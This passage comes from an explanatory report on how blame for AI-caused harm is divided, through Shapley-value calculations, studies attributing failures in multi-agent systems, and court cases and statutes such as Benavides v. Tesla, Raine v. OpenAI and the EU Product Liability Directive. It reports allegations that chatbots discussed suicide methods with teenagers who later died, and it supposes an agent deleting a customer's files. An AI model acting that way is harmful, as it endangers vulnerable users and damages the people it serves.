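
The calculation requires the chance of harm for every combination of careful and careless parties, which means 1,024 combinations for ten parties. In a real case only one combination happened, and investigators seldom have figures for the others.

Investigators can often produce the missing figures for software by running the system again with the filter switched on or the older model restored. Human decisions, such as whether a manager would have read a warning, are much harder to rerun. Investigators can also test how much a doubtful figure matters. If the chance of harm with a careless developer and user were 0.6 instead of 0.4, the shares would be 44.4% for the developer, 16.7% for the deployer and 38.9% for the user. The developer would still have the largest share, but the deployer's share would fall by about a third.

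Investigators must also decide what each party would have done if careful. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that the parties outside the group under consideration do whatever makes the harm least likely. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. If they had braked, the first car would have had a 20% chance of failing to stop and the second a 60% chance. The chance of a crash would then have been 12% (0.2 × 0.6), so the avoidable part of the risk is 0.88. The Shapley value divides this 0.88 into 0.64 for the first car and 0.24 for the second.

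The first car gets a larger share because its braking was more likely to work. That is fair if ice alone explains the difference. But if the second car's owner had neglected its tyres, this would reduce its share, unless the analyst treated the state of the tyres as another choice. A court would also normally compare each party's conduct with reasonable care, a lower standard than the best possible conduct.

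A company can change the shares of responsibility by splitting in two. Suppose the developer in the main example moves its safety testing to a subsidiary, and the model is dangerous only if both companies are careless. There are now four parties, although the product has not changed.

| | Developer's side | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 40.7% | 24.1% | 35.2% |
| Two companies, danger only if both are careless | 51.9% | 18.5% | 29.6% |
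| Two companies, danger if either is careless | 29.6% | 29.6% | 40.7% |

The objection is serious because AI products often come from long chains of suppliers, and companies choose their own legal structure. A variant that the mathematician Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977 partly answers it by dividing the harm among groups, then dividing each group's share among its members. If the two companies count as one group, their combined share stays at 40.7%. A court could reasonably group a parent company with its subsidiary. Deciding whether to group a developer with an independent supplier would be harder, and the decision would change everyone else's share.

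All of these rules are open to the objection that causal contribution is not blame. The user's 35.2% might come from trusting an answer that any reasonable person would have trusted. Mu and Najib say that they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) adds that the Shapley value can assign more blame to parties that contributed more to the task. A hospital's most active nurse could therefore get a larger share of the blame than a colleague who did nothing.

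Measuring contributions to the risk of harm instead of to the task removes much of that last problem, because careful work that adds no risk gets a value of zero. A court can also use the Shapley value to divide responsibility only among parties that breached a duty, but it has to be decided separately who they are. If the user in the main example did nothing wrong, the court would treat the user's behaviour as part of the background. The chance of harm would then be 0.1 even with a careful developer and deployer, leaving 0.8 to divide. The developer would get 62.5% of that and the deployer 37.5%.

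### Finding the culprit among AI agents

Some of these problems are easier when the contributors are AI agents working as a team, because developers can log every step and run the task again. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language models can tell from these logs which agent caused a failure. The tests mostly involve research questions and software repairs, not injuries, and the models normally have to name one agent instead of dividing the blame among several.

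Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 systems of AI agents for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). They called an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Several errors can pass this "but for" test, so the researchers chose the earliest. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs. They were unsure about 15–30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. Language models identified the responsible agent with at most 53.5% accuracy and the decisive step with at most 14.2%.

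*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a different rule to 220 failures. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent assigned to check facts misses the error, the rule assigns responsibility to the checker, because the task could still have succeeded until the check failed. Zhang and colleagues' rule would normally assign it to the agent that invented the fact. The Shapley value would assign half to each agent if the failure required both errors. When different companies run the agents, the choice of rule could therefore determine which company appears responsible.

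Chen and colleagues also measured how much complete records help. When the model was given only what the agents had written, it named the right agent in 54% of cases and the right step in 17%. When it was also given the instructions and other inputs each agent had received, and details of how the system was set up, those figures rose to 66% and 30%. Letting the model rerun parts of the task helped only slightly.

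*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on the failures Zhang and colleagues studied. The table gives the best result for each measure, so results for different measures sometimes come from different models or methods.

| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
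| Zhang and colleagues, all logs | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, complete logs | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, complete logs and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues, shorter logs | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues, longer logs | 82.1% | 39.3% |

The newer models are clearly better, especially at finding the right step, which the best method in 2025 found in only about 9% of the longer logs. The new study's percentages for those logs are consistent with a test set of just 28 failures, so the 82.1% could easily be several points too high or too low.

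Zheng and colleagues also found evidence that small models contain more information about the failing step than their answers show. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a model with seven billion parameters. On the shorter logs, the classifier found the right step in 47.6% of cases, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14.3%. Some of this gain may come from the training, because the classifier had learned from labelled failures and the model had not.

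The labels may also be part of the problem. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently read 289 logs and marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the marked steps, and 56.1% were marked by only one expert. For example, one expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another might think it equally sensible to start by writing code.

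In and colleagues conclude that many failures have no single correct culprit, and that earlier tests made language models look worse than they were. They scored models on how well each ranked the steps by the experts' level of agreement, with a perfect ranking scoring 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on both longer logs (0.44, compared with 0.13 for random rankings) and shorter ones (0.79, compared with 0.31). The argument is persuasive for errors that several agents share. But the experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so they may have disagreed mostly about minor errors and less about the main one.

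A step marked by two of the three experts has a "consensus rate" of 67%. This is the share of experts who thought the step contributed to the failure, so it doesn't justify assigning 67% of the loss to the company that ran the agent. Investigators could use the marked steps as a list of errors to test. With two suspected errors, they would run the task many times with both errors, with each one alone and with neither, and measure the failure rate in each case. They could then calculate the Shapley value from those four rates.

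## How courts and statutes have divided AI harms

Judges and juries have divided fault between careless parties for decades, mostly without the formal rules described above. They hear the evidence and choose percentages that seem fair. The law then determines who pays each share and who bears the loss if one party can't pay.

### One loss under four rules

*Comparative fault* is a legal rule that assigns each party a percentage of the blame for one harm. Suppose the patient in the pharmacy example lost $100,000, and a jury assigned 60% of the fault to the pharmacy, 30% to the chatbot's developer and 10% to him. His 10% share would reduce his claim to $90,000. According to *Dividing Responsibility* (2020), courts in most American jurisdictions must consider how far a victim's own carelessness contributed to the harm.

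Under *joint and several liability*, he can claim the whole $90,000 from either company, and the one that pays must try to recover the other's share. Under *several liability*, each company owes only its own share. The two rules give him the same amount if both companies can pay, but not if the pharmacy is bankrupt. The table also shows two compromise rules, with $40,000 of the loss assumed to be economic (medical bills and lost wages) and the rest pain and suffering.

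| Rule | Patient receives if both can pay | Patient receives if the pharmacy is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| Joint liability for economic losses only | $90,000 | $54,000 |
| The bankrupt party's share is divided among the others, including the patient | $90,000 | $75,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $90,000 | $90,000 |

California uses the second rule. The developer owes $36,000 for the economic losses, which is all of them except the patient's own 10%, but only 30% of the other $60,000 in losses. Under the third rule, the developer and the patient divide the pharmacy's $60,000 share in proportion to their own faults, 30 to 10, so the patient absorbs $15,000 of it.

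The developer pays everything the patient receives in the last column, so the choice of rule can triple what it pays without changing its share of the fault. Supporters of joint liability think a careless company, rather than the injured person, should bear the risk that its partner goes bankrupt. Opponents think it is unfair for a company with 30% of the fault to pay for 90% of the loss because it is the only one with money. The dispute matters for AI because a small business may deploy a model from one of the world's richest companies.

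Florida replaced joint liability with fault shares in 1987 but kept an exception for some economic losses, according to the law firm RumbergerKirk's *Potential Exposure Under Florida's Evolving Joint and Several Liability Landscape*. The legislature narrowed the exception in 1999 and largely abolished it in 2006. Under the current statute, which FindLaw reproduces, a defendant can ask the jury to assign fault to someone who isn't a party to the case, even an unnamed person. The defendant must prove that this person was at fault. If the jury agrees, the victim has to find that person and collect their share of the damages, or go without it.

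This rule would hurt victims of anonymous AI misuse, but the statute exempts actions based on an intentional wrong. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), the Supreme Court of Florida held that a careless business could not reduce its liability by assigning fault to a criminal whose attack its carelessness had made foreseeable. A family that lost its savings to a voice-cloning scam could use the same reasoning against the software's maker. The maker might then owe the whole loss, but only if the family could identify it and prove it was careless.

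### Tesla's third of the blame

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and felt around for it while his foot pressed the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe then struck a young couple, Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

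McGee settled with the plaintiffs, who then took Tesla to trial in *Benavides v. Tesla*. They argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, monitored drivers' attention better and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor who testified for them, later said on a Bloomberg podcast that the car had detected the end of the road and the parked vehicle but had not warned McGee or braked.

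Tesla blamed McGee alone. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that McGee had admitted he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. That admission shows that his carelessness was a cause, but not that it was the only one. The comparison with other cars is more relevant, because Florida law judges a design by what was technically possible when the company made the product. But the plaintiffs proposed, among other things, preventing drivers from using Autopilot on that road, which is different from expecting the car to rescue a driver at 62 mph.

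In August 2025, a jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. The table shows how this split affected compensation, in millions of dollars.

| | Benavides Leon's family | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full loss | 59.00 | 70.00 | 129.00 |
| Tesla's 33% | 19.47 | 23.10 | 42.57 |
| McGee's 67% | 39.53 | 46.90 | 86.43 |

Because Florida uses several liability, Tesla owed only the amount in the middle row. The plaintiffs could not collect McGee's $86 million share from Tesla, even if he had settled for much less. His settlement did not reduce what Tesla owed either, since Florida's 2006 change ruled out such deductions in most cases, according to the law firm Hawkins Parnell & Young's *How Settlement Credits Work* (2019). Under full joint and several liability, Tesla could have owed up to $129 million, less any credit for the settlement. California's compromise would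 have produced the same division by fault as Florida's rule, because the award was entirely for non-economic losses.

The shares would have mattered even more if McGee had been the claimant. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the cars' own drivers, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). In most states, a driver with 67% of the fault would recover nothing. Florida has had such a rule since 2023, so a driver injured there today would recover half his losses if a jury put his fault at 50%, but nothing if it put his fault at 51%.

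### What the 33% means for the punishment

The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. Florida normally caps these at three times the compensation "awarded to each claimant". Tesla and the plaintiffs disagree about whether that means compensation before or after the deduction for McGee's fault.

| Compensation used for the cap | Amount | Three times that amount |
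|---|---|---|
| Full loss | $129 million | $387 million |
| Tesla's 33% | $42.57 million | $127.71 million |

The award is within the first limit and about $72 million above the second. Tesla defends the second limit by arguing that, under the first, a company 1% responsible for a $300,000 loss would owe $3,000 in compensation but could face $900,000 in punitive damages. Tesla also cites a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court of Florida compared punitive damages with the reduced compensation, though Tesla concedes that the court did not expressly interpret the cap. The argument is serious because the judgment awarded the plaintiffs only the reduced compensation.

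Tesla's allies have also used the percentages to challenge the punitive damages. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This argument is less persuasive, because punitive damages depend on how badly the company behaved, and a company can behave recklessly even when another party contributes more to the accident. The better objection is that Tesla's conduct was not reckless, which depends on its testing and its response to earlier crashes, not on its share of the fault.

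Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July the attorneys general of those three states asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Business groups also supported Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that such verdicts will discourage manufacturers from adding safety features, since Tesla would have faced no claim over Autopilot if it had never offered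 the system. The appeal was pending in August 2026, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

### The nearest human

McGee was the user of Tesla's system. When an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the person behind the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez, was an Uber employee whose job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path, partly because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. It had reduced the number of operators in each car from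 two to one, and Vasquez, the only operator in this car, was looking at her phone.

| Party | What the NTSB found | Criminal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Failed to watch the road; probable cause of the crash | Pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023; three years' supervised probation |
| Uber's self-driving unit | Poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and no adequate protection against inattention; contributed | No charges |
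| Herzberg | Crossed outside a crossing while impaired by drugs; contributed | None |
| State of Arizona | Too little oversight of self-driving tests; contributed | No charges |

The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent more of them, so it lists every cause that somebody could correct and does not assign percentages to them. A prosecutor has to prove that a particular defendant committed a particular offence, so the two could reach different results without either being mistaken. Still, Uber had known that people lose concentration when they watch a machine that usually works. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, so no civil jury publicly divided the fault.

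The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human closest to an automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, official and public accounts emphasised the operators' errors, though the operators had been working with confusing instruments or with automation that suddenly handed control back to them.

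Elish's criticism is that Vasquez's job itself made inattention likely, and that the people who designed the job had more power to change it than she did. Elish does not claim that such operators are always blameless, and Vasquez was not. Cummings makes a similar point about Tesla, saying that the company had escaped responsibility because "the driver was the scapegoat". Elish's argument fits the Uber prosecution better than the *Benavides* verdict. The *Benavides* jury gave the driver, McGee, most of the blame, but he had been pressing the accelerator himself, and the jury still held Tesla liable for a third.

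The available evidence can also affect how much blame the driver bears. The plaintiffs' forensic specialist recovered crash data from the car's computer, and Cummings thinks no one would otherwise have noticed what the car had detected. She accuses Tesla of a cover-up. Tesla denies this and notes that Judge Bloom rejected the claim that it had withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. Whatever Tesla's motives, a jury without the data would have known much less about the software than about McGee's phone.

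### When the user is the victim

A chatbot user can't take control of the system as a driver can take control of a car, and there is no trained operator to prevent harm. The person most directly involved is the user, who may also be the person harmed. Companies that want to reduce their share of the fault may therefore have to argue that the victim was to blame.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, OpenAI attributed the harm at least partly to the user's misuse of its product. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued in August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged his isolation and discussed suicide methods with him, and that OpenAI had rushed the model to market. In its answer that November, OpenAI cited its terms of use, which required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited users from evading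 safety measures or using ChatGPT for self-harm. The company also said that Raine had a history of suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in just the way OpenAI had designed it to work. The complaint also says that the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content but did not end the conversations.

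Under California law, misuse can defeat a product liability claim completely only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI's terms of use are poor evidence that the misuse was unforeseeable, because a company that prohibits the use of its chatbot for self-harm has plainly foreseen that somebody might try. The referrals to sources of help are better evidence for OpenAI, because they bear on whether its precautions were reasonable. The plaintiffs can answer that a system that flags hundreds of messages should do more than repeatedly give a phone number.

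Even when a user's misuse was foreseeable, it can reduce damages through comparative fault. In a case over a teenager's suicide, the jury would then have to assign the teenager a percentage of the fault, judging their conduct against that of a reasonable child of the same age. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions that vary by state. If a court applied that rule, the company would owe nothing and the jury would not divide the fault.

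An earlier case came closer to dividing responsibility between two companies. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in Florida in February 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. She sued the company behind it, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, which had employed the founders and later hired them back. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She accepted that the app could be treated as a product for claims about its design, and that Google could be liable as a component maker if it had played a substantial part in integrating its technology into the app.

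That ruling matters for upstream suppliers, which incident databases often fail to record. But the court decided only whether Garcia had alleged enough for her case to continue. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle her case and others from Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not publish the terms, so outsiders don't know how the companies divided the cost. Even a published division would reflect the companies' wealth and fear of a trial as well as their fault.

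The number of such cases is growing. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. As of early December, no jury appears to have divided fault in a chatbot suicide case.

### Seventy to thirty between Meta and Google

The March 2026 verdict against Meta and Google, which McGregor describes as a landmark for software liability, divided the fault between the two companies. A young woman had told the court in Los Angeles that Instagram and YouTube had harmed her mental health since childhood. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta, which owns Instagram, and 30% to Google, which owns YouTube. It added punitive damages in the same proportions, with $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against Google.

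Meta and Google were rivals, and she had used their products side by side. A jury could compare her time on each service, the services' features and what each company knew about the risks. But a chatbot's developer and deployer contribute different things to a single product, and every hour of use involves both. The verdict is therefore a useful precedent for a person harmed by two chatbots, but it offers little help in dividing responsibility between the developer and deployer of one.

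### Europe's new product liability rules

European legislators have concentrated on making claims easier to prove. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. Until a state does so, a victim generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. The 1985 rules continue to cover earlier products.

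The revised directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it online. A claimant does not have to prove that a developer was careless to hold it liable for a defective AI system. The supplier of a component, such as the language model inside a chatbot, is also liable if the component was defective and made the finished product defective. The supplier can avoid liability by showing that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from its manufacturer's instructions, so a model's maker might argue that the chatbot company's configuration caused the defect.

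A claimant normally has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. The directive helps in several ways, although the defendant can rebut each presumption:

- A court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence that it was required to produce, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.
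- A court must presume causation if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect or causal link is likely can have the court presume it.

The last presumption would have helped in disputes like the one over Aesthetify's chatbot, where the company argued that nobody could establish which of several faults had produced the answer. A claimant would not have to identify the faulty line of code or training document. However, all the presumptions concern whether a defendant is liable, not its share of the liability.

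The directive deals with shares of responsibility mostly by protecting the victim. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and a company's liability does not fall because a third party also contributed. If the pharmacy's chatbot was defective and the jury's percentages represent each party's contribution, the developer would owe the patient $30,000 in Florida. Under the directive it could owe $90,000, after a deduction for the patient's own fault, even though the pharmacy had switched off the filter. The developer could then try to recover the pharmacy's share under national law, so responsibility would still have to be divided, but between the companies and after the patient had been paid.

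The directive lets a manufacturer agree by contract not to claim against a very small or small company that supplied a software component. This protects start-ups, but the final division of a loss may then depend on a contract that the victim never sees and incident databases don't record.

The directive covers deployers in much less detail. The pharmacy is not a manufacturer merely because it used the chatbot. It could become one by substantially modifying the product outside the developer's control, but switching off a filter that the developer made optional probably would not count. A claim against the pharmacy would normally have to rest on national negligence law.

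The directive also limits the harms for which people can claim compensation to death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses such as Jake Moffatt's air fare. Companies cannot use it to claim for their own losses, so Hugging Face, for example, could not rely on it for the breach by OpenAI's models.

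In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to fill some of these gaps. It would have covered claims based on fault, including claims against deployers. If a claimant had shown that a company had breached a relevant duty, courts could have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it foresaw no agreement.

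The incidents of 2026 have revived the debate. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, said that members of the European Parliament including Brando Benifei, Axel Voss and Kim van Sparrentak see gaps in the law, and that neither people nor businesses are fully protected when AI companies' experiments harm them. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has maintained that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. But the critics are right that injured businesses are not fully protected, because the Act mainly regulates what companies must do and lets authorities fine them, without giving those businesses a general right to compensation.

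### California's bar on blaming the machine

California took a narrower approach. Its law AB 316, in effect since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. Without this rule, if an AI agent deleted a customer's files, each company involved might have argued that nobody was responsible because nobody had told the agent to do it.

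Under the law, a defendant can still dispute that its conduct caused the harm, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or point to the fault of another person or company. The law would allow OpenAI's argument in *Raine*, because that argument blames a user and not the chatbot. Developers and deployers can also blame each other.

A court applying AB 316 would have good reason to leave the AI system off the verdict form so that jurors assign all the fault to people and companies, but the law does not specify how to divide it. The mock jurors described earlier moved a disproportionate part of the machine's share to victims and users, so omitting the system could leave the injured person worse off.

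### Percentages chosen by judgment

No court in these AI cases appears to have used a statistical method to set a party's percentage. The jurors in *Benavides* gave no reasons for choosing 33%, as is usual for juries, and they may have meant only "about a third".

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of American legal principles, lists two main considerations for juries dividing responsibility. One is the nature of each party's conduct, including how much it knew about the danger and whether it cared. The other is how strongly that conduct was connected to the harm. The Restatement gives no formula for combining the two, so a company that knew of a serious danger but made a small causal contribution could reasonably be assigned 20% of the responsibility by one jury and 50% by another.

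On a purely causal reading, the Shapley value can be used to check the Tesla verdict's 67–33 division between McGee and Tesla. Assuming Tesla's design added no danger with an attentive driver, that division would be correct if McGee's carelessness would have produced 34% as much risk in a car without the alleged defects. If it would have produced none, the shares would be 50–50. Engineers could estimate the percentage by putting distracted drivers in a simulator of both kinds of car. Jurors could use the estimate as a starting point for the causal part of their decision, then adjust for how badly each party had behaved.

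Courts have come closer to calculation in asbestos cases, where a worker may have breathed in fibres at several employers' premises before developing the cancer mesothelioma. In *Barker v. Corus* (2006), Britain's House of Lords held that each employer should pay in proportion to its contribution to the risk, which courts could estimate from the length and intensity of exposure and the type of asbestos. But many of the employers had gone bankrupt, so victims would have lost those shares. Within three months Parliament restored joint and several liability for mesothelioma, and left the employers and their insurers to settle the percentages among themselves.

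American lawyers have argued over a similar calculation. Some types of asbestos are much more likely than others to cause mesothelioma, so dividing damages by fibre potency could reduce some companies' shares to a fraction of 1%. According to the lawyer's blog Schachtman Law, companies whose products contained the more dangerous types feared that result, and claimants have resisted dividing the damages at all. An AI company whose model had a low measured error rate would have reason to favour such a calculation because it could reduce the company's share, while its customers would have reason to oppose it.
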